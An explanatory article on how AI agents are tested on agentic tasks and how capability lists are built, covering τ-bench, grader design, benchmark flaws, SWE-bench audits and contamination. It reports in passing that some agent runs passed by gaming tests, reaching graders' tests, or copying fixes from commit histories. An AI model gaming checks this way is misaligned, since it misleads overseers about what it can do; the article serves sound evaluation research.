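# How to test AI systems on tasks that require agency, and how to keep a public list of what they can and cannot do

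## What is an agentic task, and what is a state-of-the-art list?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions, receiving the results and choosing its next action based on them. Most agents today combine a large language model, which is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, with other software that turns some of its output into actions, such as a database query, a command in a terminal or a payment. An *agentic task* requires the system to choose a sequence of actions and adjust as it sees their results, whereas an ordinary exam question requires one answer.

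A *state-of-the-art list* is a public summary of the best performance AI systems have achieved so far across a range of abilities or tasks, and of what they still can't do. People who don't read technical papers usually see test results in this form. A good deal of the research these lists try to summarise is now about agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) counts more than twice as many papers mentioning "AI Agent" or "Agentic AI" in 2025 as in the previous five years combined.

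### A question and a task

The question "Which flight is cheapest?" has one answer. A system is given a table of fares and returns a flight number, and a tester compares that number with an answer key.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on requests like "Rebook my trip within the airline's rules." In one of its examples, a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket. The airline's policy forbids the change, so the agent has to refuse and then suggest cancelling the reservation and booking a new one. The customer's message doesn't mention any of this, so the agent finds it out by looking up the reservation, checking the policy and asking questions.

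The *environment* is the software or simulated world that the system acts in and changes. In the airline test, it consists of a database with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, thirteen tools for reading and changing the records, and a second language model that plays the customer. The *harness* is the software that connects the model under test to this environment. It gives the model tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act. Without a harness, a model outputs text and stops. When the text contains a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again.

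A *run* is one complete attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the final state. A *grader*, which may be a set of tests, a rule, another model or a person, decides whether the run succeeded. The τ-bench grader compares the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced, and checks that the agent's messages contain certain required facts. Two conversations can therefore differ in every sentence and both pass. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can also pass after breaking a rule, for instance by processing a return without the customer's confirmation.

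### Agency comes in degrees

The line between the two requests is less sharp than it looks in the example. If the first system had a web browser instead of the fare table, finding the cheapest flight would take a dozen searches, each depending on the one before. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an article for the French data protection authority, cites the research institute Inria's view that autonomy in action, rather than mere access to information, distinguishes agentic AI. The search doesn't meet this criterion because it changes nothing in the world. That is probably too strict for testing, because the difficulty in both a long search and a rebooking is choosing the next step from incomplete results.

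Darous also finds no universally accepted definition of the term. In *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a working paper of February 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tried to find common ground. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press account of the paper, the OECD reviewed 18 sources. All 18 mention objectives and outputs (typically actions), and most mention autonomy. Many, but not all, mention adaptiveness and influence on the environment. Only four mention data and input, presumably because every AI system has them.

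The OECD's headings omit the length of a task, perhaps because they come from its general definition of an AI system. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) addresses length by including long-term planning, meaning decisions that depend on one another over time. It also includes underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without concrete directions. Together, the published definitions describe a system that pursues a goal, acts with little supervision, takes many dependent steps, changes its environment and adapts to results.

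A system can have more or less of each property. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions from computer science, the oldest from a 1995 textbook, and derive four dimensions from them: autonomy, efficacy (the power to perceive and affect an environment), goal complexity and generality. They grade autonomy in six levels, from a system that acts only as its user dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. Goal complexity also has six levels, with agents near the bottom pursuing a single goal directly and agents near the top balancing and sequencing many subgoals, some of them difficult in their own right. The rebooking task falls somewhere in the middle because it breaks down into identifying the customer, checking the fare rules, cancelling and booking.

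Efficacy is the most awkward of the four properties and the most relevant to testing. It depends as much on the environment as on the system, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect the same underlying model's profile to vary hugely with its environment and tools. But they sort environments into simulated, mediated by people, and physical, and a live reservation system fits none of these well. Testers can't simply reset it, the agent can make a booking without going through a person, and the system isn't a physical object.

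Autonomy alone is a poor measure of agency. According to PPC Land, the OECD paper uses a thermostat as an example of a device that operates independently but cannot reason about goals. The paper grades autonomy of action by the human's role, in four levels: the human alone acts on the system's recommendations, approves each action first, can step in to stop the system, or has no involvement. A τ-bench agent works at the last level, except when it has to ask the customer for confirmation. Autonomy in this sense does not imply a will of one's own, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* sensibly restricts the term to technical automation without a human in the loop.

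A summary of the working paper, the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, reserves "agentic AI" for systems of several coordinated agents that divide up work and operate over long periods. An agentic task doesn't require such a system, and a single model in one harness can attempt it.

### The loop, step by step

Researchers usually describe an agent at work as a *partially observable Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only part of the state.

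Write $s_t$ for the state at step $t$: everything that is true of the environment at that moment, including reservations the agent has not looked up and wishes the customer has not yet mentioned. The agent takes an action $a_t$. The environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action,

$$s_{t+1} \sim P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

and returns an observation $o_{t+1}$, such as the output of a tool. The agent then chooses again, from the instruction $u$ and the record so far:

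$$a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid u, a_0, o_1, a_1, o_2, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions (not the airline's refund policy). In *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (2024), the loop continues until the agent completes the task or reaches a maximum number of steps. This maximum is the budget, which testers can also set in time, money or amount of text.

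*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats the single answer as a degenerate case of the same process, with one prompt, one response and a horizon of one step. The paper is about training, but the contrast also applies to testing. The table applies it to the two requests. Its entries for the rebooking task draw on the restatement of τ-bench in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025).

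| Element | "Which flight is cheapest?" | "Rebook my trip within the airline's rules" |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | None: the prompt holds everything | The database; the customer's identity, preferences and progress through the conversation |
| Observation | The fare table | Tool outputs, error messages, the customer's replies |
| Action | One answer | A tool call or a message to the customer |
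| Transition | The test ends | Tools update the database by fixed rules; the customer's next reply varies |
| Goal | Match the answer key | Leave the database in the right state and tell the customer the required facts |
| Budget | One response | A limit on steps, time or cost |

Zhang and colleagues treat the agent's choice as depending on the current observation. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) uses the whole history of observations, which fits the airline case better because the agent's booking at step nine still has to follow a fare rule it read at step two.

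Zhang and colleagues distinguish actions that acquire information from actions that modify the environment. A good part of agentic skill is doing them in the right order. For example, an agent that cancels a ticket before checking whether the fare is refundable may be unable to undo the cancellation.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder example by extending the airline and retail tests to a simulated bank. A customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's policies for that card and the transaction history require the agent to cancel it. Fifty-one of the tools appear only in the bank's internal documents, and the agent cannot use one until it has found the right page. The situation can also change partway through a task. Under one rule, once the agent has frozen all three debit cards, the simulated customer reports finding one in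 a jacket pocket.

The customer's replies and the model's own output both vary by chance. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) treats the transition as deterministic, which is a reasonable simplification for pure software but not for an environment that includes a person. Because outcomes vary, one success isn't enough to show that a system can do a task. When Yao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024, it completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, but its chance of completing a task eight times out of eight was only about 25%.

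The model and the harness together determine the policy $\pi$. The harness controls how much of the record the model receives at each step and affects how easy tools are to call. "GPT-4o completed 61% of the tasks" is therefore shorthand for a result from GPT-4o in a particular harness. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of eleven regulatory and industry frameworks, finds that legal definitions consistently conflate a model's capability with the architecture around it.

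### Benchmarks and lists

A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of tasks with a grader and, for agentic tasks, an environment. Different people can use it to test different systems on the same work. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the usual parts of a benchmark for customer-service agents. A domain, such as airline or retail, comes with tools, a database and a written policy, and each task adds a user scenario, a starting state for the database and the expected behaviour. A *suite* combines several benchmarks, or tasks of several kinds, to cover more than one domain.

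Such tests cover only part of agency. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) counts persistence among agency's defining properties, meaning that agentic systems operate over extended periods and accumulate state and experience. A τ-bench run involves very little persistence because it starts from a prepared database and finishes when the simulated customer ends the conversation.

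The *state of the art* on a benchmark is the best result anyone has reported so far. The typical system does worse, and a tester who put more work into the harness might get a better result from the same model. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when it no longer separates the best systems, usually because they all score close to the maximum and the remaining gaps reflect luck or faulty tasks. A benchmark on which every system scores near zero doesn't separate them either, but it may start to as systems improve.

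Public lists of these results take three main forms. A leaderboard ranks systems by score on one benchmark or suite. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, for example, ranks models by how accurately they produce tool calls. Maintainers can add a new model quickly, but readers have to know the benchmark to interpret the score. Periodic reports, such as Stanford University's annual AI Index, gather and interpret results from many benchmarks, but some of the results are old by the time the report comes out.

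The third form is a prose list, which describes in ordinary sentences what AI can and cannot do. The campaign group PauseAI publishes one called *State-of-the-art AI capabilities vs humans*, with headings that run from "Superhuman" to "Worse than most humans". The version dated 16 September 2024 puts planning under the last heading and gives stacking blocks on a table as its example. An entry like that is easy to understand, but it is much harder to tell from it which systems were tested, how, and whether the result would be the same today.

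This difficulty arises in any subject, but it is worse for agentic tasks. An exam score depends mainly on the candidate, the questions and the marking, while an agentic result also depends on the harness, the tools, the simulated user, the budget and the number of runs. The bank test of Shi and colleagues has 97 tasks, which require nine or ten tool calls on average. Among the early-2026 models they tried, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting had the best single-run result, 25.5%. When a task counted only if the agent succeeded in all four runs, no combination of model and search method scored above 13.4%. When they gave the agent the necessary documents instead of making it search, the best result rose to 39.7%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. An editor with room for one line about these results might write that AI agents can resolve about a quarter of banking support requests,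 but could equally justify an eighth, using the four-run result, or two fifths, using the result without search.

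## How is an agentic task turned into a test, and when does a pass mean success?

The figures for the banking test (an eighth, a quarter and two fifths) all assume that the grader judged each run correctly. In many well-known agent benchmarks, the grader misjudged some runs, usually because of flaws in how the task was written. One task from τ-bench's airline test shows what a task's author must decide before any model attempts it.

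### One airline task from start to finish

Yao and colleagues designed the airline's database layout, tools and policy by hand, making them simpler than a real airline's. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4 write code that filled the database with invented customers and flights between 20 American cities. After that, they wrote the tasks, including fifty for the airline.

Six of the agent's thirteen tools change records by booking, canceling, issuing compensation certificates, or altering flights, bags or passengers. The other seven look things up, calculate, or transfer the customer to a person. The software enforces some of the policy. For instance, it returns an error when the agent tries to charge a card that isn't in the customer's profile. It leaves other rules to the agent, so the booking tool accepts any number of paid bags the agent enters, and the cancellation tool will cancel a ticket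 that the policy says nobody may cancel.

In one task, a language model plays a customer called Mia Li, following a paragraph of instructions that the agent never sees. She wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on 20 May, in economy, leaving no earlier than 11 a.m. She prefers a direct flight but accepts one stop, and beyond that she wants the lowest price. She has three bags, doesn't want insurance, and hopes to pay with two travel certificates. If the airline allows only one, she wants to use the larger and put the rest on a particular credit card. She gives information only when the agent asks for it.

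The two direct flights leave too early, at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m. The cheapest one-stop route leaving after 11 costs $152 plus $103, or $255. The policy allows one certificate per booking, so $250 comes from the certificate and $5 from the card. Li's profile lists her as a gold member, and gold members in economy check three bags free, so the correct number of paid bags is zero. An agent that treated her as a regular member would charge her for two bags at $50 each and fail the test.

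The answer key is a single booking call with these values. When the tester applies that call to the starting database, the result is the one final database that the grader accepts. The reward for a run is the product of the grader's two checks,

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain every fact the key requires. Li's task requires none, so the database decides. Searches don't change the database, so the agent can make as many as it likes within its limit of 30 actions.

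This only works if the customer's wishes and the policy together leave exactly one acceptable outcome. Yao and colleagues drafted each customer's instructions, ran an agent on them, read the conversation, fixed any ambiguity they noticed and ran the agent again. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks that almost always failed. When they later examined 40 failed retail runs, they still traced four to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. Li's task may contain another ambiguity. She asks for New York and the key specifies JFK airport, but the database also has LaGuardia flights, so the key is right only if none of those suits her better.

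Later benchmarks have extended this approach. *τ²-bench*, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes it, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also calls tools, as a caller does when a technician talks them through a repair. The final state then depends on both the simulated customer and the agent. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for much of the task-writing. The model proposes a chain of database queries, executes it and picks a suitable action, and the task is kept only if that action produces exactly the target database. That check proves that a task is solvable, but it doesn't by itself prove that there is only one acceptable solution, which Yao and colleagues did so much rereading to check.

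### Four kinds of grader

Comparing databases works for grading a booking, but not a bug fix or a business plan. The main kinds of grader examine different things, and each tends to fail in a different way.

| Grader | What it examines | Typical wrong pass | Typical wrong fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | Records or files at the end of the run | The agent broke a rule on the way, or never had to act | The key omits a second acceptable outcome |
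| Unit tests | The behaviour of the finished code | The tests miss a case | The tests demand a detail the task never mentioned |
| Rubric, applied by a model or a person | A document or conversation | Fluent text covers a gap | The judge misreads a sound but unusual answer |
| Check on actions | Tool calls and logs | No rule covers the harmful action | A rule forbids a harmless route |

A final-state check can prevent some wrong passes by giving an agent no credit for doing nothing. One benchmark in *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) ignores any condition that was already true at the start and is still true at the end, but fails the run if the agent breaks a condition that was true at the start.

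The coding benchmark SWE-bench grades agents with unit tests. Each task gives the agent a resolved bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code as it stood before the fix. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the grader runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second set passed before and should still pass, which catches fixes that break something else.

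A test graded with a rubric needs evidence that its judge is reliable. *MA-Bench* (2026), which tests operational planning through written briefs, accepts a model as judge only if it agrees with the majority of experts at least as well as the experts agree with one another. The measure is $\kappa$, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On 190 verdicts by four planners, the chosen judge scored 0.54 and the experts averaged 0.43. This requirement is more lenient than it sounds, because a majority verdict averages out individual quirks and is easier to match than a single expert's. The experts' score also shows that experienced planners often disagreed about whether a brief met a criterion.

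Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, combine all these methods in a suite of 300 tasks, from scheduling to video editing. For each run they keep a trace of the agent's actions, the logs of the services it called, and a snapshot of the environment afterwards. They score the run as

$$\text{score} = s_{\text{safety}} \times (\alpha\, s_{\text{completion}} + \beta\, s_{\text{robustness}}), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1.$$

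Completion is the weighted share of the task's rubric that the agent satisfied. Robustness is the share of tool types from which the agent got a working response after an artificial failure. Safety is a multiplier, so the whole score is zero if any of 125 forbidden-action rules matches the agent's tool calls or the logs. When testers inject no failures, as in the main experiments, every run gets full marks for robustness, so an agent that completes nothing but breaks no rule still scores $\beta$, the weight on robustness. Such a run doesn't reach the pass mark of 0.75 at any weighting Ye and colleagues tried, but it raises the average score.

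The most useful experiment by Ye and colleagues tested whether a model judge could replace the rules. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the full transcript of each run, including every tool call, and the grader's source code. Across more than 2,000 runs by five models, the judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the combined grader had found, and 15 of the 118 robustness failures. When it was also given the logs, it still missed the same 12 violations and added two false alarms. The judge could see nearly everything the agent did, although Ye and colleagues present the result as a failure of grading that can't. The results differed because the grader ran the rules as code, while the judge read them and sometimes explained a violation away. Twenty-seven violations is a small sample, and the judge was measured against the rules themselves, though a blinded human review supported them.

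### Two ways for a score to mislead

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, reduce the problem to two equivalences:

$$\text{has the ability} \iff \text{completes the task} \iff \text{grader reports success}.$$

*Task validity* means that an agent can finish the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. It fails when an agent without the ability can finish by a shortcut, or when a broken website stops an agent that has it. *Outcome validity* means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent finished the task. It fails when the grader accepts bad work or rejects good work.

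Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns these conditions into items that benchmark authors can check. They compiled it from 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. The task validity items include whether the environment starts clean for every run, whether the agent can access the answers, and whether each task has a working solution to prove it can be solved. The outcome validity items depend on the grader. A text match should accept equivalent phrasings but give no credit for a list of every possible answer, and a state check should cover things that should not change, so that it catches side effects. The reporting items cover open data and code, protection against contamination, statistical uncertainty, baselines, and an estimate of how much any known flaw distorts the scores.

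Zhu and colleagues applied the list to ten benchmarks. SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD and MLE-bench cover programming and data work, Cybench covers security, and GAIA covers general assistance. In τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld, agents act in simulated services, websites and desktops. Seven of the ten had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. The table gives some of the faults they quantified in the 2025 versions.

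| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | An unchanged database counts as success on tasks the agent should refuse | A do-nothing agent passes 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent could reach the grader's tests | 100% possible with no task solved |
| KernelBench | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and a model judge nobody had validated | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
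| OSWorld, browser tasks | Live websites changed and broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |

On τ-bench, an agent that returned empty replies passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed about 35%. An agent that tries to help can fail the tasks the first agent passed, because it may change a ticket it should have left alone. But on those tasks, an agent that did nothing passes just like one that read the fare rules and refused.

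Zhu and colleagues are not quite consistent about which condition this breaks. In their introduction, they call it a failure of task validity because the agent passes without knowing any airline rules, but in their detailed findings they list it under checks on outcomes. I agree with the detailed findings, because a customer who gets no reply hasn't received the service the task describes, and the grader reports success anyway. The classification matters because it shows that the grader is what needs fixing. The grader should also require the agent to tell the customer that the change isn't possible.

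They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web software. One of its checks looked for a certain command in a database log without confirming that the database had executed it, which overstated performance by 32.5 points. Another check counted successes that agents could get through a shortcut in the test network, and closing the shortcut lowered success rates by 10%. They report that the repairs reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points in total and that security experts confirmed this.

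Benchmark authors now apply the list to their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) goes through all three parts and names the lack of a human-researcher baseline as its main gap. Such self-assessments are useful, but authors are unlikely to find shortcuts they didn't think of. In April 2026, researchers at Berkeley reported that it was possible to score highly on eight agent benchmarks without solving the tasks. This doesn't show that any particular model earned its published score that way, but a high score is now weak evidence of ability unless someone has inspected the runs behind it. Counting cheating runs as failures can also change a headline figure such as a time horizon.

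### The SWE-bench audits and contamination

SWE-bench Verified was intended as a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500. By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

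Its auditors reviewed the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers examining each one. They found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or 16% of the full set of 500. People often quote the 59.4% as if it applied to the full set. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the task never mentioned. For example, one test imports a function named `get_annotation`, although the bug report does not specify a function with that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality beyond what the task described. One such problem describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

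OpenAI chose problems that a model kept failing, so its audit was good at finding tests that reject correct work but poor at finding tests that accept wrong work. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) looked for wrong work that had been accepted. They used another project's stricter tests of the fixes that had passed for the top 30 agents on the leaderboard of 1 September 2026. The stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing fixes. Some of those rejections may be wrong, because strict tests also make errors, but a score near 80% on this benchmark evidently includes sizeable errors in both directions.

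The audit also checked for *contamination*, meaning that a model has seen the test material during training. SWE-bench uses public code that AI developers routinely train on. OpenAI first became suspicious when its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter required by the tests but not by the task, and linked it to a later release of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem, while other models checked how much each one revealed and whether GPT-5 had given the answer away. All three reproduced a reference fix or parts of a problem description from memory. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's ID.

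This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but weaker evidence about how that affected their scores, because OpenAI gives examples without a contamination rate and doesn't estimate how many points the models gained from memory. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the problems, stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

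The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, also turned out to have many broken tasks, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of it. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months when OpenAI ran a similar audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Investigating agents and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the whole set), while engineers working in parallel, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Some tests were too strict or covered too little, and some prompts left out requirements or were misleading. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports one person's separate audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable as written. That is roughly compatible with OpenAI's result, since it leaves out tests that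 are too easy to pass.

The best reported pass rate, 80.3%, is higher than OpenAI's figures seem to allow, a discrepancy OpenAI doesn't discuss. A model that solved every sound task and also passed every task whose main fault was thin tests would reach about 77% by the pipeline's count (72.6% plus 4.1%) or about 75% by the engineers' count (65.9% plus 9.4%). So either some of the "broken" labels are wrong, or models are satisfying requirements that their instructions don't contain. They could do that by imitating the conventions of the surrounding code, which is a real skill, by remembering the answer, or by looking it up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories.

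### Pass/fail or graded credit

Even a faultless grader loses information if it returns only pass or fail. To measure this loss, Dong and colleagues re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work in a command line), OSWorld-Verified, ALE-Bench (programming contests), SWE-fficiency and AlgoTune (making code faster), MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) and the tasks that the research organisation METR uses to calculate its time horizons.

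One study found that pass/fail results were too coarse to rank the leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. The top ten were within 3.6 points of one another, and no two differed by more than chance could explain. Correcting the verdicts with stricter tests made 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that weren't tied swap places, but deleting the same share of passes at random swapped about as many. The order of neighbours on that leaderboard is noise, and graded credit won't necessarily fix it. More tasks and more runs would help, and so would publishing groups of tied systems instead of ranks.

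Pass/fail scoring can also hide differences between strong systems that graded scores would show. ALE-Bench consists of 40 contests that officially give each entry a score. Under the official scoring, the ten best models fall into three statistically different groups. When Dong and colleagues instead counted a run as a pass if it beat the median human contestant, all ten fell into a single group, and five of them passed 39 of the 40 problems. Nearly half of all runs beat that contestant, some by a wide margin that pass/fail scoring didn't record. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's level split the ten models into two groups, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 then passed none of the problems. A higher pass mark on the same tasks shifts the range of ability over which a benchmark can distinguish systems, but doesn't widen it.

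Their alternative combines a strict check with a continuous score. Let $J$ be the quantity that matters, such as running time. Let $J_{\text{base}}$ be a weak baseline and $J_{\text{ref}}$ a strong reference result, usually an expert's. $G$ is 1 if the work is valid and 0 if it isn't. Then

$$s = G \cdot \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right).$$

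Suppose an agent has to speed up a database query that takes 80 seconds, and an expert got it down to 40.

| Agent's query | Pass/fail at the expert's level | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds, correct results | Fail | 0.42 |
| 40 seconds, correct results | Pass | 1 |
| 20 seconds, correct results | Pass | 2 |
| 5 seconds, correct results | Pass | 3 (4 without the limit) |
| 5 seconds, wrong results | Fail | 0 |

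With logarithms, each halving of the time earns the same credit, and the score is the same whether time is measured in seconds or minutes. The limit of 3 stops one task from dominating an average. Without it, one SWE-fficiency task on which the expert improved the speed by only 0.1% would account for a third of the total score.

Runs that pass the same test can differ widely in performance. Dong and colleagues re-ran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks with four models, three runs each, and changed the tests only to print the quantity they already measured. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass/fail results. On a task about optimising an investment portfolio, all their runs passed, but Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9-fold and the others' was 1.3-fold. The printed numbers also exposed two runs by the fourth model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that had passed by gaming the test.

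The new score only works on tasks that compare a quantity with a threshold. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks do this, and samples of 20 to 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench contained none. Mia Li's booking, for example, is either right or wrong, so there is nothing more to measure. The new score also added little where pass/fail still separated the leaders. On MLE-bench it did slightly worse, finding three groups among the top ten where pass/fail found four. Averages can also mislead, because an agent that scores 3 on three tasks and 0 on six has the same mean as one that matches the expert on all nine. Dong and colleagues would therefore report the share of valid runs first, then the average score.

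The case for pass/fail scoring is strongest when half-finished work is worthless or harmful. An agent that cancels a customer's flight but fails to book the new one has done half the steps and left the customer worse off. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior engineering work, deliberately passes an attempt only if it fully meets every criterion marked as essential. The benchmark also records a continuous score, but its leaderboard shows the pass rate.

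Ranking systems by pass rate instead of average score can change their order. *EverydayBench* (2026) passes a piece of digital office work if it scores at least 85% overall with no component below 3 out of 5. Among 19 combinations of model and harness, GPT-6 Sol in the Qwen Code harness came seventeenth by average score but eighth by pass rate, presumably because its work tended to be either very good or poor. Someone who wants finished work would care about the pass rate, though the average score might matter more to someone who plans to correct every draft. Where to set the pass mark is also a judgement. Rankings changed little for pass marks between 75% and 90%, but at 95% only about 7% of runs passed and the order became less stable.

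The formula of Dong and colleagues also gives no credit to invalid work, so the two positions differ only on valid work that falls short of the reference, like the 60-second query. Whether such work should get credit depends on whether anyone would want the result. Several benchmarks now keep both numbers. In the scoring rules that *AgentTime* (2026) collects, OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam have a partial score and a separate rule for a full pass. PaperBench, in which agents replicate research papers, has only a partial score, so "40% on PaperBench" doesn't mean that the agent replicated 40% of the papers.

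### Design rules and their costs

Before releasing a benchmark, its developers should check that an agent that does nothing fails every task and that a known correct solution passes each one. The first check takes very little effort and would have immediately shown that a do-nothing agent scores 38% on τ-bench. The second takes a lot of work because someone has to write a solution for each task.

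The grader should list every acceptable outcome and check that whatever should stay the same has not changed. Writing such graders is much of the work of building a benchmark. OSWorld's developers spent twice as much effort per task on the grader as on the task itself, according to Dong and colleagues.

The agent must not be able to reach the tests, the answers or leftovers from earlier runs. Preventing that access makes the task somewhat less realistic. *sudo L7* switches off web access, and nobody answers the agent's questions during an attempt, although a senior engineer would normally have a browser and colleagues.

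Code should check anything that a rule can state exactly, such as a forbidden payment, and a model judge should handle only what needs judgement. The rules take time to write and catch only the violations that someone foresaw. To measure the judge's accuracy, testers need a set of expert verdicts, and they need more verdicts per item where the experts disagree as much as MA-Bench's planners did.

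People should read passing runs as well as failing ones, though this is the rule most likely to be dropped to save money. OpenAI's first audit assigned six engineers to each of 138 problems, which took at least 828 reviews, and the second took 1,430. Both covered only tasks that a filter or a model's failures had already singled out. Models can now do much of the screening, but in the second audit the engineers judged 49 more tasks broken than the pipeline did.

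Keeping tasks private reduces contamination but prevents outsiders from checking them. Researchers found every fault in this section because they could examine the tasks or the runs. A reasonable compromise is to publish a sample of the tasks and let an independent auditor see the rest, though this requires paying and trusting the auditor.

When a task has a natural quantity to measure, such as running time, the benchmark should record it alongside the pass or fail result. This took one or two lines of code per task in the Terminal-Bench re-run. Keeping the scale comparable takes more work because running times depend on the machine, so testers have to measure the baseline and the reference again on the hardware they use for the agents.

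## Which abilities should a suite or list name?

A correct grader can show that an agent got Mia Li's booking wrong, but not why. The agent may have forgotten her three bags, misread the baggage rule or never looked up her gold membership. A developer needs names for such failures to fix the agent or to guess how it would do at a hotel desk, and the editor of a public list needs names for its rows.

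### Five frameworks

Five published frameworks name abilities, each for a different purpose. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes how to measure how close AI systems are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as having all the cognitive abilities that people have. The OECD released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators in 2025 so that policymakers could compare AI with the abilities people use at work and school. *Understanding AI Trajectories* (Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues), written for the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, draws on interviews, a workshop and a literature review to identify what still prevents AI from automating most cognitive work. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists abilities that could enable harm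 on a very large scale. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) want to predict whether a particular model will succeed on a particular task.

| Framework | Items | Where agency appears |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | Perception; generation; attention; learning; memory; reasoning; metacognition; executive functions; problem solving; social cognition | Divided among several items |
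| OECD | Language; vision; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; knowledge, learning and memory; critical thinking and metacognition; manipulation of objects; robotic intelligence | No scale of its own |
| Heitmann and colleagues | Hard-to-verify tasks; long tasks; complex environments; reliability; adaptability; original insight | In most items |
| Shevlane and colleagues | Cyber-offence; deception; persuasion and manipulation; political strategy; weapons acquisition; long-horizon planning; AI development; situational awareness; self-proliferation | Planning is an item, and several others depend on it |
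| Zhou and colleagues | Attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; calibrating knowns and unknowns; mind modelling; logical, quantitative and spatial reasoning; five fields of knowledge; atypicality; volume | Hardly at all |

In the DeepMind protocol, testers first give the system a broad set of private tasks, each aimed at one ability, and an independent party checks the tasks and results. The testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they compare the system's results with the distribution of human results for each of the ten faculties, which produces a profile instead of a single score.

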